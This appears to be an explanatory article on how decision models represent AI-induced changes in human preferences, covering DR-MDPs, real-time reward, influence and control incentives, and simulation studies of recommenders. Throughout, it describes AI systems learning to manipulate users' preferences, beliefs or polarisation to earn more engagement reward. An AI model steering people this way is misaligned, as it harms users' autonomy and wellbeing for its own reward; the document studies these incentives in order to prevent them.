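# Modeling AI-Induced Changes in Human Preferences in Sequential Decision Models

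## How does a decision model represent preferences that change?

Models of AI-induced preference change describe an AI system that serves a person whose preferences can shift over time, partly because of what the system does. They belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act as people want, and they draw on older work in economics and philosophy on changing tastes. The usual examples are chatbots and recommender systems, which choose what a user of a news or video platform sees next. Someone who uses either for years may come to care about different things than they did at the start.

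Most work on AI decision-making assumes that a person's preferences are fixed and focuses on how to learn them and act on them. The models that drop this assumption extend a standard model, the Markov decision process.

### The standard model

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that repeatedly observes a state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Take the heating controller in a family's house. The state is the indoor temperature and the time of day, and the actions are heating and not heating. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action. The reward function R assigns a number to each step, say −1 for an hour of burning fuel and +3 for an hour in which the family is at home and warm. A policy, written π, is a rule giving the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation.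 The horizon H is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent takes into account. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1} \,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for step t, $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, which can depend on the state, the action and the next state.

The best policy can depend on the horizon. Suppose it is five o'clock, the family comes home at six, and the house takes an hour to warm up. With a horizon of one hour, the best policy is to leave the heating off, since heating earns −1 and nothing more before six. With a horizon of two hours, the best policy is to heat now, which earns −1 + 3 = 2.

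Now suppose the family spends a winter at 23 degrees and comes to find 20 degrees rather cold, though it used to suit everyone. By March, the reward function that was right in November no longer matches the family's preferences, and the controller's own behaviour caused the change. A model with a single R, fixed before the agent starts, has no obvious way to represent this change or its cause.

### A family of reward functions

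Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proposed a model that does have a place for it, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). It has five elements:

- S, the set of states of the outside world, as in an MDP.
- Θ, the set of cognitive states θ that the person may be in.
- A, the set of actions open to the AI.
- A transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of the next outside state and the next cognitive state together.
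- A family of reward functions $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, one for each θ.

The transition function lets the AI's action change the person's cognitive state as well as the state of the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can evaluate any step, including steps when the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a household can have a preference in November about how warm the house should be in March, and this may differ from the preference they have in March.

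A person's cognitive state, θ, is whatever in them determines how they evaluate outcomes at a given time, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The definition is this broad because engineers usually infer a person's reward function from clicks, ratings or demonstrations rather than writing it down. Carroll and colleagues therefore define $R_\theta$, informally, as the reward function that the best available inference method would return if applied to the person in state θ. Such methods generally assume that people are fully informed and "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. People are neither, so their mistakes and moods affect the inferred reward. For example, a weak chess player appears to be trying to lose, and someone who swore off doughnuts and then ate one appears to prefer doughnuts.

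This is a broader use of the word "preference" than usual. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants the AI to serve it, but few people would say that person's values have changed. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in belief or appetite should ideally not count as a change in reward function. But excluding beliefs and appetites would require separating them from preferences, and the researchers doubt that current methods can do this. The separation would also require value judgements. For example, if beliefs get their own variable, someone must still decide whether to evaluate outcomes using the person's actual beliefs or correct ones.

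There seem to be two ways to find a single true reward function behind a person's shifting reports. One is to model human error so well that every apparent change of preference turns out to be a known bias, but earlier impossibility results show that behaviour alone does not, in general, reveal biases and preferences separately. The other is to put the person in conditions where their judgements are free of error, calm and completely informed, but nobody knows how to do this. A true reward function may still exist, but current methods could not distinguish a person who had one from a person whose reward function changes.

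### Bob and the conspiracy content

The running example in Carroll and colleagues is a very small DR-MDP. An AI system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy content or do nothing. The outside world has only one state, so only Bob's cognitive state varies. It is either "natural" or "influenced", and in the influenced state he is a conspiracy theorist. Whichever state he is in, showing him the content puts him in the influenced state at the next step, and doing nothing puts him in the natural state.

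| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Reward according to influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |
| Bob's next cognitive state | natural | influenced |

Each row of rewards applies at every step, whatever state Bob is in at the time. Natural Bob gives −100 to being shown conspiracy content, and the same −100 to being shown it later, when he would enjoy it. This makes some sense, since someone who thinks poorly of conspiracy theorists might well say that he would not want to be shown such material, least of all if he had already become one.

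A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of $R_\theta$, using the same θ at every step. If the AI shows Bob the content at k of the H steps, natural Bob's total is 10(H − k) − 100k, or 10H − 110k, which is highest when k is zero. Influenced Bob's total is 100k − 100(H − k), or 200k − 100H, which is highest when k equals H. Over ten steps, never showing the content gives a total of 100 for natural Bob and −1,000 for influenced Bob, while always showing it gives −1,000 for natural Bob and +1,000 for influenced Bob.

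No policy is best for both, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy π maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})]$ for every θ in Θ. They restrict Θ to reachable cognitive states, those that occur with positive probability under at least one policy, so selves that Bob could never become don't count. An ordinary MDP is the special case with a single θ, so it is never ambiguous.

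Changing preferences produce ambiguity only when no single policy is best under every cognitive state. Suppose influenced Bob were miserable and scored every step at −100 whatever the AI did. His preferences would still differ from natural Bob's, but he would rate all policies equally, so doing nothing would be optimal for both.

The definition also compares policies only within each cognitive state, so multiplying all of influenced Bob's scores by a thousand would leave the ambiguity unchanged. Adding the two Bobs' scores together, however, requires a common scale for different selves of the same person, which philosophers and economists have long disputed.

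### Influence as a departure from inaction

People change without any help from AI, so a model needs some way of telling how much of a change is the system's doing. Carroll and colleagues compare what happens under the AI's policy with what would have happened under an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, by which the AI always does nothing. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over such sequences under the inaction policy, and a policy π influences the reward if it produces any other distribution:

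$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

If Bob starts in his natural state, he stays there permanently if the AI does nothing, so a policy that shows him conspiracy content at the start influences him in the ordinary sense, by changing him. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would return to his natural state after one step if left alone. An AI that keeps showing him the content also influences him, even though he stays the same, because preventing a change that would otherwise have happened counts as influence.

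The definition also covers both good and bad influence. A language tutor whose pupil comes to love French poetry has influenced the pupil's reward function, just as the conspiracy recommender has influenced Bob's. The influence does not have to serve any purpose of the AI's. An agent built only to act as randomly as possible would influence people if its actions happened to change their reward functions. A separate concept, the influence incentive, is needed to determine whether an objective gives an AI a reason to influence people. Any change in probability counts as influence, however small, and measuring the size of an induced preference shift requires additional tools.

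The weak point is the baseline, because some systems have no way to do nothing. A chatbot can more or less stay silent, but a news feed has to show something. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait, and clickbait leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. They treat showing news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would probably do that by default, though they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. The choice determines which policy counts as influencing users. If news is the default, a policy of serving clickbait influences users by disillusioning them, whereas if clickbait is the default, a policy of serving news influences them by preserving their trust.

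Where no inaction policy exists, the natural reward evolution is undefined, and "influence" has no meaning until somebody supplies a substitute baseline. The rest of the model still applies, since optimality with respect to θ and normative ambiguity are defined without reference to inaction. Carroll and colleagues defend the idealisation as useful for theory, and add that settings where inaction is especially hard to define call for more caution about influence. Even where inaction is well defined, "natural" may be a misleading word for what follows from it. For the heating controller, inaction means a winter without heating, and it would be odd to call a family's preferences natural because they had got used to wearing coats indoors.

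### Putting θ into the state

The state in an MDP can include anything, even Bob's mind. Defining one reward function over enlarged states $(s_t, \theta_t)$ gives an ordinary MDP that standard algorithms can solve, so readers who know MDPs may suspect that a special model for changing preferences is unnecessary.

When the AI first shows Bob conspiracy content, he starts the step in his natural state and ends it in the influenced state, so the single reward function could assign the step either −100 or +100. The obvious convention is to use the state he is in at the start, which gives −100 for this step and +100 for every later one. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective real-time reward, since it scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step. Choosing this objective means taking a substantive position on whose evaluation counts, and enlarging the state gives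 no reason to prefer that position to the alternatives. Real-time reward also discards information. Two cognitive states, two actions and two possible judges make eight judgements, and it uses only four. The omitted judgements include natural Bob's opinion of what the AI does to him once he has become a conspiracy theorist, which is the one many people would most want to consult.

The alternative is to enlarge the state without specifying the reward function, but the resulting MDP leaves the objective as open as the DR-MDP does and has less notation for describing the options.

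Carroll and colleagues prove that a DR-MDP can be converted into an ordinary MDP once there is a rule for scoring trajectories. Let ξ be a complete trajectory, the record of all outside states, cognitive states and actions, and let U be any rule that assigns it a number, U(ξ). In the new MDP, each state contains the whole history up to that point, and the reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is U(ξ). Every trajectory gets the same score in both models, so the two models have the same optimal policies. Some choices of U do not require the full history; real-time reward, for example, requires only the current θ. Once U is chosen, finding the best policy is a familiar computational problem, though the number of possible histories grows quickly with the horizon. Enlarging the state cannot settle which U to use, and there are at least eight candidates.

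### Hidden interests and separate beliefs

Other researchers use θ differently. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) starts from the way engineers build recommenders with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. The state records recent behaviour, such as a user's clicks in each of n categories over m periods, and no part of the MDP represents the user's mind. An action is a recommended item or bundle of items. The reward is engagement, such as clicks or likes. A discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones, and takes the place of the fixed horizon used in other models.

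Kasirzadeh and Evans then use a thought experiment to show that a user's recorded behaviour does not capture all of their interests. Two students have just joined a platform, which recommends the same three articles on student politics to both, and both click on all three. One clicks because she cares about politics, the other because his friends are in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, but if it now recommends an article on federal politics to each, the first student is more likely to click. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable $\theta^T$ for the interests that behaviour has not revealed. They draw it in a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. One arrow runs from the user's present interests to the next state, because interests affect clicks. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's later interests,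 because what people read can change what they care about. They claim only that this second effect can exist, and offer no theory of its size or direction.

Here reward comes from clicks, and the user's interests, θ, matter only through their effect on clicks. This describes many commercial systems fairly well and shows how a recommender could gain reward by changing its users. But without $R_\theta$, the model cannot express whether a user would have objected to the change or would be glad of it. The DR-MDP can express both, but it assumes that the modeller knows every reward function and how people move between them. Carroll and colleagues sketch how one might learn these by grouping people who share a cognitive state, inferring one reward function per group, and estimating the transitions from records of many people over time. This requires that different people can be in the same cognitive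 state and change according to the same rules, and that the researcher can observe which state each person is in. The example of the two students shows how hard that last condition is to meet.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide up what the DR-MDP lumps together. They hold that preferences come in four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity (a person's lasting commitments and sense of who they are) and abstract values. In their model θ encodes all four, while a separate variable b holds the person's beliefs about the world. They also distinguish the AI's action a from the interaction structure m, meaning the way the system frames options and asks for input, which designers and institutions settle. At each step, the present state of the world, θ and b, together with a and m, determine the joint probabilities of the next state of the world, the next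 θ and the next b.

Separating b from θ would be useful in Bob's case, because conspiracy content might persuade him of something false, give him a taste for the genre, or both. The two-state DR-MDP treats these as the same event. With separate variables, the model can express that a good refutation would undo the false belief but might leave the taste unchanged. The layers also allow for a Bob who enjoys the videos but is ashamed of watching them. The added structure is hard to measure, because neither θ nor b is observable and the same clicks are compatible with many combinations of the two. Kanwal and Tran offer their equations as a sketch to build on, and leave open whether a layer should be a utility function, a distribution over rankings or something inferred from language. They use the extra structure mainly to state limits on how an AI may change a person.

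### Changing tastes in economics

Economists were writing down models of this sort decades before anyone applied them to AI. The best known is probably the account of addiction that Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy gave in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). Their consumer has a utility function u(c, y, S), where c is present consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else and S is a stock of past consumption, a sort of accumulated habit. In its simplest form the stock grows with use and decays at a rate δ:

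$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c - \delta S$$

In a harmful addiction, a larger stock of past consumption makes the consumer worse off overall but increases the benefit they get from the next dose. Someone who has smoked for twenty years enjoys life less than a non-smoker but gets more out of a cigarette. In Becker and Murphy's model, the consumer foresees both effects and maximises discounted lifetime utility, so taking up the habit can be rational.

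This model treats an apparent change of taste as a change in S, the consumer's habit, under a fixed utility function. George Stigler and Becker had defended that approach on methodological grounds in 1977, arguing that economists explain more by holding tastes constant. In the language of DR-MDPs, S is a θ placed inside the state, and the consumer maximises a discounted real-time reward. This objective settles whose evaluation counts, because each moment's utility depends on the consumer's habit at that moment and only the lifetime total matters. The model therefore has no way to give separate weight to a young non-smoker's horror of becoming an addict.

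Other economists allowed a person's successive selves to disagree. In 1955, Robert Strotz studied people who make a plan but no longer want to follow it when the time comes, and who must either bind themselves in advance or choose a plan they will keep to. The later models that Kanwal and Tran list include some that split the agent into a short-term and a long-term self, and others in which people have preferences over menus of options, so that someone may pay to have a temptation removed. In models of state-dependent utility, hunger or strong emotion changes what an outcome is worth. In reference-dependent models, expectations determine what counts as a gain or a loss.

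In Becker and Murphy's model, as in Strotz's, the person whose tastes change is also the one who decides. A smoker, for example, chooses to smoke and later has the craving. In a DR-MDP, the AI chooses the action but Bob's preferences change, and someone other than Bob may have written the AI's objective.

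## Why would an AI rewarded for satisfaction change what people want?

Suppose that whoever writes the objective for Bob's AI means well and chooses real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The choice has some appeal, since Bob is the one living through each moment. But an AI can raise this total either by giving Bob more of what he likes or by making him easier to please, and the formula counts both the same way. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. If the assistant's reward depends on her later satisfaction, it may get more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by continually urging her to eat vegetables. She would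 then be sincerely content while eating badly.

### The arithmetic of converting Bob

Bob starts in his natural state, in which he gives −100 to conspiracy content and +10 to being left alone. If the AI shows him the content at each of H steps, the first step earns −100 and turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each of the remaining H − 1 steps earns +100. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, whereas leaving him alone earns 10H. Converting him is therefore better when 90H exceeds 200, so at three steps or more. (If being left alone were worth zero to him, the condition would be H > 2, which also means at least three steps.) Over ten steps, conversion earns 800 and inaction earns 100. Mixing the two does no better, since waiting gives up steps worth +100 and stopping earns −100.

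A long enough horizon outweighs any fixed objection from natural Bob, because he objects once while influenced Bob approves every day afterwards. Even if −100 understates how much natural Bob would hate the first showing and he gave it −10,000, converting him would still earn more total reward than not converting him from the 113th step, which is less than four months at one recommendation a day. Conversion would never earn more if the objection grew with the horizon, but Carroll and colleagues answer that this would be a kind of strategic voting, in which natural Bob inflates his score to outvote his later self. If influenced Bob may do the same, each can always raise his score to outvote the other.

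The incentive can arise even when a person's selves agree. In another example from the paper, a person in an ordinary state gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, and in an altered state gives 25 and 20. Both selves prefer being left alone by five points, but the altered self scores both options 20 points higher. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50. Influencing them at every step except the last earns 0, then 20 for each of the next eight steps, then 25, for a total of 185. The AI gains by moving the person into a state in which they give higher scores. This result assumes that different selves' scores can be added on a common scale, which is disputed.

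An AI can also gain reward by shifting people towards preferences that their environment makes easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot playing a cooking game in which each soup needs three deliveries of onions and one of a plate. The player enjoys some jobs more than others, and doing a job makes them like it more. Someone who cares only about onions gets three enjoyable deliveries per soup, while someone who cares only about plates gets one. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until a player who prefers them switches to carrying onions and comes to enjoy it.

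### Why clicks amount to real-time reward

When a recommender is rewarded for clicks, each click depends on the user's cognitive state at the time, $\theta_t$. The reward at step t is therefore in effect $R_{\theta_t}$, and adding up clicks over a horizon gives real-time reward. This is true whether engineers train the system on logs of past behaviour or on a simulated user fitted to those logs, and neither method requires them to represent θ explicitly. Recommendations change users in regular ways that affect later clicks, so a system that learns which recommendations lead to more clicks will learn to exploit those changes too.

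Influencing users can also increase a system's reward by making them more predictable, and therefore easier to serve. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives this as an example of an incentive, which it informally defines as existing when a behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training. A user who will click on anything about one football club is easier to keep engaged than one with wide and changeable interests.

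Engagement only approximately matches real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues derive the match on three assumptions: the system's records reveal the user's cognitive state, people in the same state change in the same way, and the training data cover the relevant states. The first assumption can fail, as with the two students who clicked on the same articles for different reasons. Where the assumptions fail, the learned reward mixes the evaluations of different people, and of the same person with different preferences. Carroll and colleagues expect this mixture to create influence incentives too, but ones that are much harder to analyse. Clicks are also a poor measure of satisfaction, since people click on many things they think badly of. A recommender therefore approximates real-time reward for the preferences that clicks reveal, which may differ from the preferences users would describe.

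Chatbots can have the same structure if users rate each reply as they read it and developers train the model to maximise the sum of ratings over a conversation. Each rating then depends on the user's state at that moment. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot to get thumbs-up ratings from users.

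### A general result

Bob's example shows that real-time reward can favour influence. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person's reward function, meaning that $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every optimal policy $\pi^*$. Real-time reward gives Bob's AI an influence incentive at horizons of three or more steps, but not at one or two, where leaving natural Bob alone is best. Because the definition covers every optimal policy, there is no influence incentive if even one of them leaves the person's preferences to develop as they would have anyway, though training might still produce one of the others.

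Their Theorem 1 gives a condition under which a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. It applies to DR-MDPs with a finite number of states and the following features:

- The person has two possible cognitive states, $\theta_0$ at the start and $\theta_\Delta$ after influence.
- Each action has a certain outcome, and the person moves to $\theta_\Delta$ only if the AI takes a particular influence action in a particular state of the world that it can reach.
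- The person never returns from $\theta_\Delta$ to $\theta_0$.

Suppose the AI follows policy π from world state s and cognitive state θ, and let $r_t$ be the real-time reward it earns at step t. Its long-run average per step is

$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{n-1}}{n}$$

Let $s'_\Delta$ be the state of the world just after the influence action, and let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that never change the person. If some policy π and some ε > 0 satisfy

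$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) \;-\; \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) \;>\; \epsilon$$

then real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the AI can eventually earn more per step from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then with enough time every optimal policy changes them.

The AI needs a fixed number of steps to reach the right state and take the influence action, so the reward it loses in the process is a fixed amount, C. After that it gains an average of g per step. Over H steps the advantage of influence is roughly gH − C, which is positive once H exceeds C/g. For a version of Bob who never recovers from his conversion, the AI gets 110 less reward in the first step than if it had left him alone, and 90 more in each later step. The original Bob falls outside the theorem because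 he recovers after one step of inaction, but the arithmetic is the same for him because the AI is rewarded for continuing to show him the content.

The assumptions simplify the proof, and relaxing them does not always remove the incentive. Suppose showing Bob the content converted him only one time in twenty. If he forgot the failures, the AI could keep trying, and the break-even horizon would be longer but still finite. If the first failure drove him off the platform for good, the incentive would disappear, because trying would yield an average of 5 per step in the long run, compared with 10 for leaving him alone. If the change were reversible, and Bob drifted back unless the AI periodically showed him something he disliked, those showings would lower the long-run average, and the AI would have an incentive to influence him only if that average stayed above 10.

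Whether the AI gains from converting Bob depends mostly on the condition on averages. If conversion made Bob miserable whatever the AI did, it would not be worthwhile over any horizon. But the condition does not seem hard to meet. A platform can probably move its users towards many different sets of preferences, and it would be a coincidence if the ones they arrived with were the easiest to satisfy.

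### Short and long horizons

Some researchers have recommended keeping AI systems short-sighted, which Theorem 1 might seem to support. Others have described systems that influence people even though they look only one step ahead, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by pointing out that the horizon affects influence in several ways. A system trained over fewer than N steps cannot discover influence that takes N steps, such as teaching someone a difficult concept, because it cannot carry it out. A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for any reward lost along the way. However, the total reward may then Include later harm that a shorter horizon leaves out.

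All three effects appear in one constructed example. The AI must either leave a user alone throughout, for a reward of 1 per step, or influence them throughout. Influencing them yields a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, after which the user's preferences have changed. The reward is then 9 for the next step, then 8, then 7, and so on, as if the novelty were wearing off.

| Horizon | Total from leaving the user alone | Total from influencing the user |
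|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −10 (too short to change them) |
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

With a horizon of one, the AI cannot change the user. With a horizon of two to five steps it can, but doing so would lose more reward than it gains. Influence is optimal from six to fifteen steps. From sixteen, the total includes enough of the decline that influence is no longer optimal. Lengthening this system's horizon from five steps to ten would therefore create an influence incentive, and lengthening it from ten to twenty would remove it. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. The example is contrived, and Theorem 1 does not cover it because the long-run averages with and without influence are equal.

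Clickbait is a more familiar case of influence that is optimal only for a short-sighted system. Suppose, for illustration, that a user who trusts a recommender gives it a reward of 10 for ordinary news and 12 for clickbait. One piece of clickbait leaves the user permanently disillusioned, after which they give 4 for news and 3 for clickbait. A system that looks one step ahead shows the trusting user clickbait because it earns more immediately. A system that looks two steps ahead starts with news, because two items of news earn 20, while clickbait followed by news earns 16. If it plans afresh at each step, it keeps showing news indefinitely. Over a hundred steps, the short-sighted system earns 408 and the other earns 1,000, so showing clickbait lowers the system's total reward as well as disillusioning the user.

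The two-step system behaves well here only because there is always another step to come. If the interaction ended after two steps, the best plan would be to show news and then clickbait, for a total of 22, because the user's disillusionment would come too late to lower the total. Even a long horizon leaves out harm that comes after it ends, and the total never includes harm that doesn't affect engagement. For example, the total stays the same if a user comes to despise their neighbours but clicks as often as before.

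Designers also face many kinds of influence at once, each with its own break-even points. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait may let the system discover how to form addictive habits in users, which takes longer but earns more reward. Shortening it may bring the clickbait back. A short horizon also makes a system less capable, since much of a tutor's or therapist's useful work takes many steps.

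It can even be hard to tell what horizon a system has. In 2016, according to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube chose each recommendation by its predicted effect on how long the user would watch in that session. Such a system is short-sighted in form, since it picks the item with the highest score. But the score depends on the videos that come later in the session, which the system also chooses. Each time engineers deploy the system, collect new data and retrain the predictor, they carry out one round of policy improvement, a standard procedure in reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated rounds converge on the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session. In practice this may not happen, because accurate prediction is difficult, users change for other reasons, and platforms filter and reorder the results. As a rough rule, though, the effective horizon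 of a regularly retrained recommender is the longest period covered by the measure it predicts.

### Reading incentives from a causal diagram

Designers rarely have the numbers that calculations like these need. They are more likely to know which things can affect which others, and they can show this with arrows in a causal influence diagram. The diagram has no loops, and researchers usually draw the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. An arrow into a decision instead shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

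Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to separate changes that help an agent to earn reward from changes that merely happen along the way. They rely on an earlier definition of an instrumental control incentive. Take an agent that makes a single decision A, and let X be some variable, such as a person's preferences. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the agent's total reward and $\mathbf{pa}^A$ what it observes when it decides. Now imagine that the agent acts optimally, but X alone takes the value it would have had under some other action a, and call the resulting total $\mathcal{U}_{X_a}$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

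$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_a} \mid \mathbf{pa}^A\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^A\,\big]$$

To apply the definition to a longer interaction, one can fix how the agent will behave later and consider only its present decision. If Bob's AI has a horizon of three, its best first action is to show him the content, which leaves two steps with influenced Bob, worth 200. If everything else stayed the same but Bob's state were what it would have been if the AI had done nothing, those two steps would be worth at most 20. Because these values differ, the AI has a control incentive over Bob's preferences.

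A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender diagram, one such path runs from a recommendation to the user's next interests, then to the following record of clicks, and then to a later reward. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive over the user's interests.

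A control incentive is different from an influence incentive, and an AI can have either without the other. With a horizon of two, the best policy for Bob's AI is to leave him alone, so it has no influence incentive. It still has a control incentive, because if Bob became a conspiracy theorist without the AI giving up any reward to change him, the last step would earn 100 instead of 10. The one-step clickbait recommender has what Carroll and colleagues count as an influence incentive, because its best action always disillusions a trusting user. But it has no control incentive, because it gets its reward before the loss of trust has any effect, and the user's later trust can't change any reward that counts. With a longer horizon, trust does affect later rewards, and the recommender has a control incentive to keep it, so a control incentive over someone's preferences is not always bad for them.

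A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. A diagram "admits" an incentive if some set of numerical relationships consistent with its arrows would produce one, but the actual relationships may not. For example, the arrow from recommendations to interests may represent an effect too weak to change any click. If there is no path, there is no control incentive whatever the numbers are, provided the diagram isn't missing an arrow.

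An incentive also doesn't establish what a trained system will do, because both definitions concern optimal policies and training may not find one. *Reward is not the optimization target* points out that reinforcement learning is guaranteed to reach an optimal policy only under certain conditions. If the guarantee always held, the essay argues, a person's own learning algorithm could force them to become a drug addict. Similarly, if a recommender never showed anyone enough conspiracy content in training to convert them, it would have no data on how much reward converts produce. Experiments, including simulations of trained recommenders, can test whether systems do learn to exploit such opportunities.

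A system can also change people's preferences without any control incentive. For example, a recommender rewarded only for sending less data would favour short text over video, and after a year its users may have lost their taste for long films. If the reward depends only on what the system sends, users' tastes have no effect on it, so the system has no incentive to steer them. The change is a side effect, though it may matter just as much to the users.

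How much this difference matters for safety depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A part of the world is stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. If people's political beliefs are stable, removing the control incentive over them, as path-specific objectives aim to do, would remove most of the danger. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that these beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think critically and face many competing influences, but they regard proving stability as an open problem. Carroll and colleagues doubt that stability holds in many real settings, and cite Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender as a case where it appears to fail. Their definition of an influence incentive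 therefore includes side effects.

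## What evidence is there that this happens?

The first experiments on whether trained systems learn to change people's preferences used simulated users, because a researcher can set a simulated user's preferences and measure them exactly.

### Short-sighted systems that invest in the future

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender whose developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. Such a system can score better by improving its predictions or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's data caused by its own behaviour. The term covers changes in what individual users like, but also cases where some kinds of user leave and others stay, even if nobody's preferences change.

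Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn to act on it, for example because it gets credit only for its immediate reward. They suspected that changing the training method could reveal such an incentive even if the objective stayed the same.

They built two very small environments to check, which they called unit tests. In one of them, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

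| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | +½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the present step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −½ per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect. Cooperating would mean accepting a loss now to bring about a more rewarding state, as a recommender does if it gives up clicks today to change a user.

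With ordinary training, the agents almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation became common in large populations. An agent's score at selection time depends partly on its own earlier moves, so selection can favour agents that invest in the future even though each one is set to ignore it. Cooperation also sometimes arose without selection. In three of five runs, a simple Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. This was apparently because an agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation and high reward tend to occur together.

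Their third environment was a toy news recommender. Simulated users grew more interested in the topic of whatever article the system put at the top, and visited more or less often depending on how much the article interested them. Users' interests and visits would therefore shift somewhat under any training method, and the experiment tested whether population-based training increased the shift. Over 20 runs, it made the recommender more accurate and users' interests change faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more shift above 60% accuracy and less below, so only fairly competent recommenders seem to have exploited their influence on users.

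The users were simulated with a few lines of code, so the size of these shifts is not evidence about real platforms. The finding about selection may still apply to them. If a company built a recommender that looks only one step ahead, tried several versions for a month each and kept the one with the most clicks, it could unintentionally select for long-term influence. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating agents among copies of the environment, so that no agent benefited from the later effects of its own actions. Rotation largely worked in the unit tests but not in the simulated recommender. Farquhar and colleagues later used the same recommender to test a different remedy.

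### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans call the behaviour they were looking for user tampering, and define it in two stages. Tampering is learnable for a recommender if the system can change users' hidden interests and would gain expected reward by doing so. The recommender exploits tampering if its learned policy π differs in at least one state from π′, the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later interests:

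$$\exists s:\ \pi(s) \neq \pi'(s)$$

This comparison separates a system that uses its influence from one that only has influence. The baseline, π′, differs from the inaction policy because it actively recommends but has no influence to exploit. The definition also includes some behaviour that most people would welcome, such as avoiding clickbait to keep users' trust.

In one simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. The simulation represents the user as three probabilities of clicking, one for each source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and 0.1 for each of the others. There are also moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right users. The recommender's only information is how often it has recommended each source and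 how many clicks each has received.

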